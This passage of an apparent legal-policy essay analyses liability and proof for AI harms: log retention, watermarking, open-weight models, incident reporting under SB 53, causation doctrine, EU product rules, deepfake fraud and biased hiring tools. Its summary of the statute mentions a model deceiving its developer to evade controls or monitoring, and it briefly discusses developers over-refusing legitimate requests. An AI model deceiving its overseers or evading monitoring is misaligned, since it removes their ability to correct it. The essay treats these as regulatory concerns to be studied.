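Logs are the best evidence when they survive. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, so a fraudster can get rid of the provider's copy before the victim has found a lawyer. Courts can stop this once a lawsuit has begun. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised chats. But the Times is a large newspaper and knew whom to sue. Such an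 order also cannot recover chats that were already erased.

Provenance marks can help a victim who has only the output. Some are signed labels in a file's metadata, which often disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a social network. Others are watermarks in the content itself. A common method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model more likely to choose from one of them. About half the words in ordinary text come from the favoured halves. The chance of an ordinary 200-word passage containing 140 or more such words is about one in 100 million. Paraphrasing a watermarked passage weakens this evidence, and a short message may contain too few words to test.

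California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in the pictures, video and audio that their systems generate. The marks must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The requirement doesn't cover text. Even a perfect mark would show only that a system made a video, so the victim of a faked video would still need the provider's logs, or the police, to find the person who asked for it.

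Incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI systems. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, has recorded more than a thousand incidents, mostly from news reports. Such records can help a plaintiff show that a developer should have foreseen a danger. But because journalists write about unusual or dramatic cases, nobody can use the database to calculate how often a product harms its users.

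### Open-weight models and missing records

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, it runs on their own computer and sends the developer no record of its use. Investigators can look for traces on the computer, but they have to find its owner first. The user can also switch off the software's watermarking.

Ramakrishnan argues that requiring victims to prove causation can therefore reward developers for releasing models in a riskier way. Suppose a developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it logs every request, or publish the weights. If it keeps the model, there is a 1 percent chance that a criminal will use it to do $100 million of damage, and victims would have a 50 percent chance of proving the model's role. If it publishes the weights, the chance of such an attack rises to 3 percent, but the chance of proof falls to 5 percent.

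Under strict liability, the developer can expect to pay $500,000 if it keeps the weights private and $150,000 if it publishes them. Publishing triples the expected harm, from $1 million to $3 million, but saves the developer $350,000.

A negligence rule can reverse this incentive. If keeping the model on its own servers counts as reasonable care and publishing it does not, the developer owes nothing in the first case and can expect to pay $150,000 in the second. This gives the developer a reason to be careful, though a weak one when $3 million is at stake. A court would also have to consider the benefits of publishing. Ramakrishnan notes that an open-weight model good at cyberattacks might help defenders more than attackers, and that independent researchers can study it.

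Liability can also discourage testing, because a test that finds a danger is evidence that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points to lawsuits over toxic substances, where manufacturers have had the same incentive not to investigate. Regulators can require chemical and car manufacturers to test their products or report hazards, which partly offsets that incentive, but AI developers face much less pressure to do either.

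However, test results can also help a company defend itself. In Raine v. OpenAI, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed. Liability probably encourages tests that a company expects its model to pass and discourages tests that might reveal a problem it cannot fix, even though the second kind is more valuable to the public.

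Switching to strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that a company knew about a danger would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan thinks the switch might even make the problem worse. When plaintiffs no longer have to prove carelessness, proof of causation helps them more, so a company has more to lose by creating that proof.

The law punishes companies for destroying evidence mainly when they should already have expected a lawsuit. A US federal judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to a company, but only if the company meant to keep it from the other side. A company that routinely deletes its logs after a month, or never keeps any, usually faces little risk under this rule.

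### What California and New York require developers to report

Mandatory reporting can counteract the incentive to stay quiet. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

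- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning roughly that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

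The definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Ramakrishnan notes that these dangers include a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, also targets extreme dangers from the most advanced models, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

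These laws will produce little evidence for ordinary victims. A bank fraud, a false accusation in an AI summary or a bad medical answer would not normally count as a critical safety incident. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so an injured person cannot use that law to get one. The laws do more to help the state notice rare, very serious events, and California's whistleblower protections make it harder for a company to hide them.

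The penalties are small next to the damages that a developer might avoid by staying silent. Suppose a developer fears a $243 million verdict, as in Benavides, and is certain to pay a $1 million penalty if it conceals the incident. Concealment still saves it money on average if it cuts the chance of losing by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But if the cover-up is discovered, the damage to the developer's reputation could easily cost more than the penalty.

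### Proving causation step by step

Suppose an AI system tells a man he can safely mix two cleaning products. He mixes them and the fumes injure his lungs. Proving that the system gave bad advice would not be enough to win a negligence case against the developer.

He first has to prove but-for causation, meaning that he would not have been hurt without the answer. A saved chat makes it easy to prove what the model told him, but not what he would have done otherwise. If he mixed the products before he asked, the claim fails. Causation is much harder to prove when a chatbot user who was already ill dies by suicide, or when a criminal could have got the same help from another model.

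He also has to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused his injury, which some scholars call tortious-aspect causation. Releasing a model is not careless in itself. If the developer's mistake was to skip a safety test, the man must show that the test would have prevented his injury. Suppose the test had a 70 percent chance of revealing the bad advice, and if it did, there was a 70 percent chance that the developer would have corrected it. The chance that testing would have prevented the injury is then 49 percent. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so he would narrowly lose, even though the developer was careless and its model gave the advice that hurt him. A jury would not calculate this precisely, but it would have to answer the same question.

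A firm that adapted the model for household advice and a shop that put it on its website without a warning may also have contributed. A harm can have more than one but-for cause, so the man may be able to win against all three. In Benavides, the jury could hold Tesla responsible for a third of the loss without deciding that McGee was blameless. But the victim, unlike the companies, does not know how they divided the work. Each company can blame another's part of the system, and he may need documents from all of them to find out which part was at fault.

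Sometimes a plaintiff can prove that one of several defendants caused the harm but not which one. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter responsible unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The rule could help someone injured by one of two careless AI agents working on the same task. It would be much less useful to the victim of a phone call in a faked voice that any of dozens of programs could have generated, because most of the programs' makers did nothing to that victim.

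### When only statistics can show the cause

For some harms, no record can show whether an AI product caused a particular case. Suppose ten million people use an AI diet coach, and some of them develop a liver disease that also affects people who have never used it. Researchers may be able to show that the disease is more common among users, but not which users would have stayed healthy without the product.

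They can estimate the probability of causation from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of the disease among users divided by the rate among similar people who do not use the product:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If a product raises the rate of a harm from 2 to 3 cases per 100,000 people, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of every three cases among users, two would have happened anyway and one is extra, so the probability that the product caused any particular case is one third. If the rate rises from 2 to 5, the RR is 2.5 and the probability is 60 percent.

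Under the usual standard of proof, this difference decides the outcome. The table assumes that each case of the disease causes a $1 million loss, every user who has it sues, and there is no other evidence about the cause.

| | Rate rises from 2 to 3 per 100,000 | Rate rises from 2 to 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among users | 300 | 500 |
| Cases the product caused | 100 | 300 |
| Probability of causation | 33% | 60% |
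| Harm the product caused | $100 million | $300 million |
| Damages under the usual standard | $0 | $500 million |
| Damages under proportional liability | $100 million | $300 million |

The company pays nothing for the 100 cases of liver disease it caused at the smaller increase, because every claimant loses. At the larger increase, every claimant receives full compensation, including 200 who would have become ill anyway. Some American courts have explicitly adopted the dividing line, a relative risk of 2. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1995), a federal appeals court required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

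The threat of liability therefore gives a company a reason to lower RR from 2.1 to 1.9, which eliminates everything it would owe, but no reason to lower it from 1.9 to 1, which would prevent far more disease.

Proportional liability would fix this by making the company pay each claimant the loss multiplied by the probability of causation. Each of the 300 claimants in the first example would receive about $333,000, and the company would pay $100 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. The main objection is that the 100 people whom the product made ill would receive only a third of their losses, while the 200 it did not harm would also be paid. The rule could also invite lawsuits over tiny risks, although at an RR of 1.01 each claim would be worth about 1 percent of the loss, which would rarely cover the cost of an expert witness. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by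 collecting the $100 million as a single penalty, without deciding which cases the product had caused.

Either approach depends on a reliable estimate of the relative risk, and the formula makes several assumptions:

- **Users and non-users are otherwise alike.** People might turn to a diet coach because they are already unwell, which would make the product look more dangerous than it is.
- **The claimant is typical.** A user who drank heavily or ignored the coach's advice has a different probability from the average user.
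- **The product does not prevent any cases.** If it causes 50 cases and prevents 50 others by sending people to a doctor, the overall rate does not change. The formula then gives a probability of zero, even though the product made 50 people ill.
- **The product does not simply bring the disease forward.** Someone who would have become ill ten years later has still suffered harm, but may not show up as an extra case.

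Chance also affects the estimate more when a product has fewer users. With ten million people in each group, 300 cases among users and 200 in the comparison group would give a 95 percent confidence interval for RR of about 1.25 to 1.8. With one million in each group, 30 cases and 20 cases would give an interval of about 0.85 to 2.6, so the researchers could not rule out that the product was harmless, or that it had more than doubled the risk.

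AI makes it harder in practice to prove what caused a harm. Developers change their models every few months, and two users may get different advice from the same version. Researchers also need to know who used the product and how much, and the company usually holds that information.

### Can negligence law cope with opaque models?

Weil argues that negligence has a serious weakness because it requires the victim to link the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. AI models are so opaque that nobody can trace the path from a missing test to a harmful answer. In the cleaning products example, strict liability would require the injured man to prove only that the model's answer caused his injury, not what the test would have achieved.

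Ramakrishnan replies that courts rarely need to look inside a model. They decide cases about human mistakes without understanding the brains of the people who made them. In cases about car design, they consider the manufacturer's policies, its decisions and the vehicle's accident record, and they could do the same for AI.

Courts have also relaxed the rules of proof when applying them strictly would have defeated many deserving claims. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, the victim can seldom prove that they would have obeyed a warning. Many courts therefore start by presuming that the victim would have obeyed it. This "heeding presumption" lets the case reach a jury on fairly weak evidence. A similar presumption could help with AI. If a developer skipped a test, the court could assume that the developer would have run it properly and acted on the result.

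In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Her family could not easily prove that she would have survived on the normal dose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Other courts have gone at least as far. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard. Nobody had seen the sailor for more than five hours, and a search might well have failed, but the court awarded full damages.

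Ramakrishnan's best-known example is Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriages that later caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. These daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay according to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

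These cases counter much of Weil's argument. If a saved conversation shows what the model said and the developer's files show that the developer ignored a known danger, a court would probably let a jury decide whether more care would have prevented the injury. Juries usually give a single verdict on carelessness and causation, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help the plaintiff on both. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability might not make these cases much easier to win, since judges who could no longer ask whether the developer was careless might become stricter about causation.

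The precedents are less helpful when the victim cannot show that a particular AI system was involved. The woman in Zuchowicz had a prescription, and the sailor's family knew which ship he had fallen from. Sindell helped plaintiffs who could not identify the manufacturer, but they knew that the drug was DES, and every company's DES carried much the same risk. AI models differ greatly in their safeguards, so a developer with half the market might be responsible for a twentieth of the fraud. Nobody knows the market share of an open-weight model that people can copy freely. Strict liability would not help either, because a plaintiff would still have to connect the harm to the defendant's model.

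Courts also relax these rules case by case, and American states differ, so a victim deciding whether to spend heavily on a lawsuit cannot be sure that a court will apply a presumption. A legislature can provide more certainty by writing the presumption into law.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. The directive makes both easier to prove.

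A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. In a case like Benavides, the court would presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to produce its crash data after such an order, whether or not it had hidden the data on purpose.

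The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the injury. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

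The directive addresses much of Weil's concern about opaque models, but only for some harms. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely economic losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A disclosure order does not help a victim who does not know which company to sue.

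The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have filled some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for discrimination and economic losses. A claimant would have had to prove that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the harm. A court could then have presumed that the breach led to the output, if this was reasonably likely. With that presumption, the man with the cleaning products would not have needed to prove what a missing safety test would have found. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems before a lawsuit began, to help victims decide whom to sue.

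The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. If an AI system wrongly rejects a European for a job or a loan, that person therefore still depends mainly on national rules of proof and older EU laws on discrimination and data protection.

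## Fraud and impersonation

"AI fraud" can refer to two different harms. In the first, an identifiable company deceives its customers, either about what its AI can do or through a chatbot that gives them false information. In the second, a criminal uses AI to imitate a voice, fake a video call or write thousands of phishing messages to trick people into handing over money or passwords. Victims of either can usually measure their losses in money, but a court can reach the company far more easily than the criminal.

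### Companies that deceive their customers

In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI. It accused the company of telling small businesses, since at least February 2023, that its services would bring them substantial earnings and that a refund guarantee protected them.

Almost every condition for enforcement was present. Customers knew whom they had paid, and they noticed when the earnings and refunds did not arrive. The company had made the promises in its own marketing. The FTC did not have to explain how the AI worked or show that anyone had been careless, because a business breaks the FTC Act if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them.

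The case fell short only because Air AI and its owners could not pay. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it for that reason. They will pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of the judgment. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

Lawyers call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI-washing". The FTC brought thirteen such cases between 2024 and May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The sums in these cases are often small. Of the cases in the table, Texas brought the one against Pieces Technologies and the FTC brought the others.

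| Company | Claim about its AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI | Customers would make substantial earnings | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable |
| accessiBe | Its tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million payment |
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | $193,000 payment |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | Order to stop, no payment |
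| Pieces Technologies | Its summaries of medical records almost never contained serious errors | Promise to disclose accuracy, no payment |

The sums are small partly because the Supreme Court, in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds from a federal court. The agency can still seek refunds there if a company has broken certain rules, as it alleged Air AI had, but for other deceptive claims it usually has to go through a slower administrative process first. It can recover large amounts from defendants that have the money. In the 2025 fiscal year it obtained more than $1.8 billion for consumers over deceptive and unfair practices of all kinds, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to a congressional committee.

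Some false claims are harder for customers to notice. Cox Media Group and two partner firms sold small businesses a product called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near people's phones and televisions and send those people matching advertisements. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the product had no such capability. A shop that bought the service could see its advertisements running but not how the firms had chosen the audience. The FTC did not need a customer to notice the deception, because it can demand a company's internal documents before it sues.

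A company can also mislead customers by accident. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. He had a screenshot of the chat as evidence, and the small-claims tribunal was cheap enough that a claim of that size was worth bringing.

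### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime that year at $20.9 billion, up 26 percent from 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or about 4 percent. Most of that money, $632 million, went to investment scams. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice, took just over $5 million.

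These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole took more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise AI may have been involved. The gap between that total and the losses reported as involving AI does not prove this, since some of the scams may have used no AI. But a victim who exchanged messages with a stranger for months would have had little way of knowing whether software wrote them. Some of the figures could also be too high, because a complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund mentions AI even if the criminals never used any.

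Other official figures are less specific about AI. Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC and its partners in 2025, which overlaps with the FBI's total because the two agencies share data. The FTC cites research showing that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for unreported cases, it estimates that consumers may have lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, compared with just over $12 billion in reported losses.

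Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in Britain in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The report sorts these losses by type of scam and method of payment, but not by whether the criminal used AI. Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not show how much AI had added to fraud, because some of those scams would have worked without it.

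Victims of impersonation usually discover the loss within days, but an investment or romance scam can last for years. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being cheated.

### The Arup deepfake case

In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. The worker then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. RTHK (2024) reported that criminals had faked everyone else on the call using recordings of real online meetings.

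The criminals had recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody on the screen was responding to the worker, and they sent further instructions afterwards by instant message, according to China Daily (2024). The Standard reported that the supposed chief financial officer spent most of the call giving investment instructions and then ended it in a hurry. Within a week the worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

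*Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) says the police received a report on January 29, after the money had gone. They had made no arrests by early February and were still investigating in the middle of the year. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, the South China Morning Post reported. *Arup Deepfake*, by the security company PurpleSec, says that as of early 2025 no arrests had been announced and no money had been recovered. There has been no public sign since then that Arup got any of it back.

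The police knew which accounts had received the transfers, but knowing the accounts seldom leads to the organisers. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026* (2026) explains that criminal groups in Hong Kong recruit "money mules", who often live in mainland China, to open and manage accounts for them. Nobody has publicly identified the software that made the fake colleagues. If it was an open-weight model, its developer would have no record of this use.

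By mid-2024, Hong Kong police had solved one of the city's three deepfake video scams, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. They arrested nine members of a local group that had used face-swapping software to apply for loans. That case involved HK$200,000, one thousandth of Arup's loss.

A similar case in Singapore ended much better. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how criminals impersonated a company's chief executive on a Zoom call on March 25, 2025. The victim sent them about US$499,000 the next day, and they moved almost all of it to Hong Kong. He realised what had happened on March 27, when they asked for another US$1.4 million. The police in the two cities recovered more than S$670,000, nearly all of the money. Because the banks could still find it,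 the police did not need to know who the criminals were or which AI tool they had used.

### Prosecuting fraudsters or regulating tools

a16z uses fraud to illustrate its case against regulating AI development. It asks whether society would prevent more fraud by prosecuting fraudsters or by making everyone who builds a tool assess how others might misuse it. The firm's answer depends on the authorities being able to find fraudsters, or at least the money.

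The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze 58 percent of that money, or $679 million. But those cases were fewer than one in 250 of the complaints the FBI received, and the frozen money equals about 3 percent of all reported losses. Freezing works best when the victim reports a bank transfer quickly, but more than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency. Victims do not always get the frozen money back.

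There seems to be no official figure for the share of AI frauds that end in prosecution. Cooperation between the FBI and the Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025, while Americans filed more than 80,000 complaints about the kinds of scam that illegal call centres run. That is one arrest for about 460 complaints, but the ratio makes the police look worse than they are because one gang can have hundreds of victims. In December 2025, for instance, Indian police arrested six people they accused of defrauding more than 600 Americans. The FTC says its referrals to prosecutors have led to criminal charges against hundreds of fraudsters since 2003, but it received three million fraud reports in 2025 alone.

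The extra enforcement money that a16z wants would help, but some of the obstacles are in other countries. To gather evidence abroad, the FTC may have to hire local lawyers and ask a foreign court for help, which the court can refuse. Some countries allow no evidence-gathering before a lawsuit begins, and many will not enforce another country's civil penalties. The agency also concedes that the risk of a civil case does not always deter people willing to commit crimes.

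These figures weaken a16z's claim that prosecution is the better way to prevent fraud, at least when the criminals are abroad. They do not show that assessing tools would work. An honest request to pay an invoice and a fraudulent one can have identical wording, so a developer might learn from an assessment that criminals could misuse its model, but not what to block. Criminals could also switch to an open-weight model.

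The FTC has increasingly gone after the American businesses that foreign scammers need. Paddle, a British payment company with an American subsidiary, agreed to pay $5 million in 2025 over claims that it had processed payments for two tech-support schemes in Cyprus. The FTC has also sent more than 30 warning letters to internet phone companies that let illegal calls into the country.

### Making banks pay

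Britain has gone further by requiring banks to refund many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Ordinary law had given these victims little protection. In Philipp v Barclays Bank (2023), which concerned a couple who had sent £700,000 to criminals in the United Arab Emirates, the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally has no duty to refuse a payment its customer has clearly authorised.

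The refund rules began in October 2024. They cover individuals, charities and very small businesses, and work as follows:

- The payment must go from one UK account to another. Transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank do not count.
- The victim must claim within 13 months.
- The bank can deduct £100 from the refund and does not have to pay more than £85,000, as the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sets out.
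- The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half.
- The bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

The victim does not have to identify the criminal or the AI tool, or prove that a bank was careless. Both banks are easy to find because the payment record names them. However, a British company of Arup's size would get nothing, and even the maximum refund would be less than half a percent of Arup's loss.

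In the first year of the rules, banks refunded 88 percent of the losses covered. Including payments outside the rules, victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud got back 61 percent of their money in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2024 and 42 percent in 2020. Victims of investment scams recovered only 48 percent. UK Finance notes that people can take years to recognise such a scam, by which time the 13-month limit for claims may have passed.

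The effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. An independent review found that APP fraud fell by £73 million in the policy's first year and that the benefits exceeded the costs, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). UK Finance's figures from the banks show a 19 percent rise in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance attributes the difference to how fraud is measured. Its figures count a scam when a bank confirms it, so some of the 2025 losses came from scams that began before the refund rules took effect. They also include payments that the rules do not cover. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp rise in fraud through international and same-bank transfers, which one would expect if the rules worked and criminals moved to payments outside them.

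Splitting the cost of refunds between two banks weakens each bank's incentive to prevent fraud. If banks refund 88p of every pound stolen, each pays 44p. A receiving bank that could prevent a pound of fraud by spending 50p on checking new accounts would lose 6p, though the two banks together would save 38p. The rule still gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules, which it is in the best position to spot.

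#### Do refunds make people careless?

A common objection is that customers will take fewer precautions if they expect a refund. The £100 deduction is meant to prevent this, but it has much more effect on small payments. It is about 15 percent of the £671 lost in the average purchase scam, where someone pays for goods that never arrive, but about 0.1 percent of an £85,000 loss.

The British figures offer some evidence against a general rise in carelessness. Losses from scams in which a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone genuine fell by about 13 percent in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the person who turns out to be a criminal, such as fake investments, rose by 35 percent. If customers had become less careful in general, losses from both would probably have risen. Banks have better defences against diverted payments because they can check whether the name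 on the account matches the person the customer wants to pay. That check doesn't help when the customer trusts the criminal. Still, some customers may have become less careful about investments or online shopping.

Banks object more strongly that the rules exempt social media platforms. In 2025, 66 percent of APP fraud cases began online and another 17 percent by phone or text message. Platforms can earn money from fraudulent advertisements, but only banks and other payment firms have to refund victims. UK Finance, which represents the banks and so has an interest in making others pay, calls this an "asymmetry of liability". The argument is sound, because a platform can remove a fake advertisement before thousands of people see it, while a bank sees only the payments that follow. But online cases tend to be small and account for only 32 percent of losses, so making platforms cover two thirds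 of losses would charge them too much.

Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that Britain was still the only country that required refunds for APP fraud. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a narrower rule for platforms. A platform that failed to remove fraudulent content after being told about it would have to compensate a bank that had refunded a victim.

### When should an AI developer pay?

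A bank can see a suspicious payment and hold it, but an AI developer usually sees only a request for text or a recording. After the fraud, it may be unknown whose model the criminal used. Many American victims would also need a new law to get compensation from the developer, because their losses are purely financial.

a16z acknowledges the appeal of charging the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Developers can change how a model behaves and users cannot. But a16z argues that developers would respond by refusing broad categories of legitimate requests.

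The strength of this argument depends on the product. Suppose a company sells voice cloning, and checking that each speaker has agreed to have their voice copied would cost $200,000 a year and prevent $5 million of fraud. The company will check if it has more than a 4 percent chance of having to pay for that fraud. Even poor tracing might make the chance that high, particularly if the company puts a hidden mark in its recordings.

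Suppose a general-purpose model could prevent the same $5 million of fraud only by refusing many requests for business emails. Honest users would lose $20 million in value, but the developer would lose only $3 million in revenue, because people often value a service at more than its price. If the developer were certain to have to pay for the fraud, it would refuse the requests and save $2 million, but society would be $15 million worse off.

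Both calculations assume that criminals do not switch to another tool. If free software can clone a voice just as well, the consent check prevents little fraud. Liability therefore makes most sense for developers of specialised services that criminals cannot easily replace, or for developers that keep serving a customer they know is running scams.

In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The agency alleged that some subscribers had used it to generate large numbers of reviews that were almost certainly false, and it obtained an order banning the review-writing service. It cancelled the order in December 2025, saying that its complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

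### Scoring the two kinds of fraud

| | Latency | Diffusion | Attributability | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by an identifiable company | Low | Medium | High | Partly |
| Fraud by criminals using AI tools | Low | Low | Low | Partly |

Some cases do not fit these scores. Active Listening's customers might not have discovered the truth for years, and investment scams often score medium for latency. The average loss reported to the FBI was $20,699, which would often justify a lawsuit if the victim had someone to sue. The loss from a typical British purchase scam is too small to justify one. How much a dishonest company can repay depends on how much money it has left, and recovering money from a criminal depends mainly on how quickly a bank can freeze the transfer. Attributability rises to high for payments that the rules require a bank to refund, because the victim has to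 identify only the bank.

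## Discrimination in automated decisions

A job applicant who gets a rejection knows which company sent it. The company usually has records and money and is within a court's jurisdiction, so several conditions for enforcement are met. But the applicant cannot see whether software decided the case, or whether it rejects people of one race, sex or age more often than others. A rejected applicant may therefore never suspect anything unlawful, whereas fraud victims usually find out eventually that their money is gone.

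Even a full explanation of a single decision may not reveal discrimination. Suppose a screening tool marks down anyone who has taken a long break from work. It has no information about sex, and every woman it marks down did take a break. The harm shows only when someone compares the rejection rates of men and women, and usually only the employer or the software's developer can do that.

Applicants also have little time to act. Before suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, they must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The deadline is 180 days, or 300 days in most states, and it generally runs from the rejection, even if the applicant learns of the pattern of discrimination years later.

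### Proving disparate impact

Most claims about biased software rely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991.

Suppose a screening tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30 percent and 21 percent, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of disparate impact.

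That rule takes no account of luck, so courts also look at a significance test:

z = (difference between the two rates) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the overall selection rate, 25.5 percent, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The result is 0.09 ÷ 0.0195, or about 4.6. Courts usually treat anything above two or three as significant. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a million.

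The two tests can disagree, depending on the number of applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 21 | 0.70 | 1.5 | Fails | Could be chance |
| 1,000 | 300 and 210 | 0.70 | 4.6 | Fails | Significant |
| 100,000 | 30,000 and 29,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 | Passes | Significant |

A small employer's records may therefore fail to show that its tool is biased, even if the bias is severe. A tool that many large employers use can pass the four-fifths rule and still cause 500 women to miss out on an interview.

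A significant result does not prove that the tool is unlawful, because the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. Suppose 400 of the men and 280 of the women can do the job, and the tool selects three quarters of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. It selects 300 men and 210 women, the same numbers as before, even though qualified men and women have the same chance of being selected. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. The employer would also need a trustworthy measure of who can do the job, but its own past performance ratings may be biased. Even if the defence succeeds, the women can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good method with a smaller gap.

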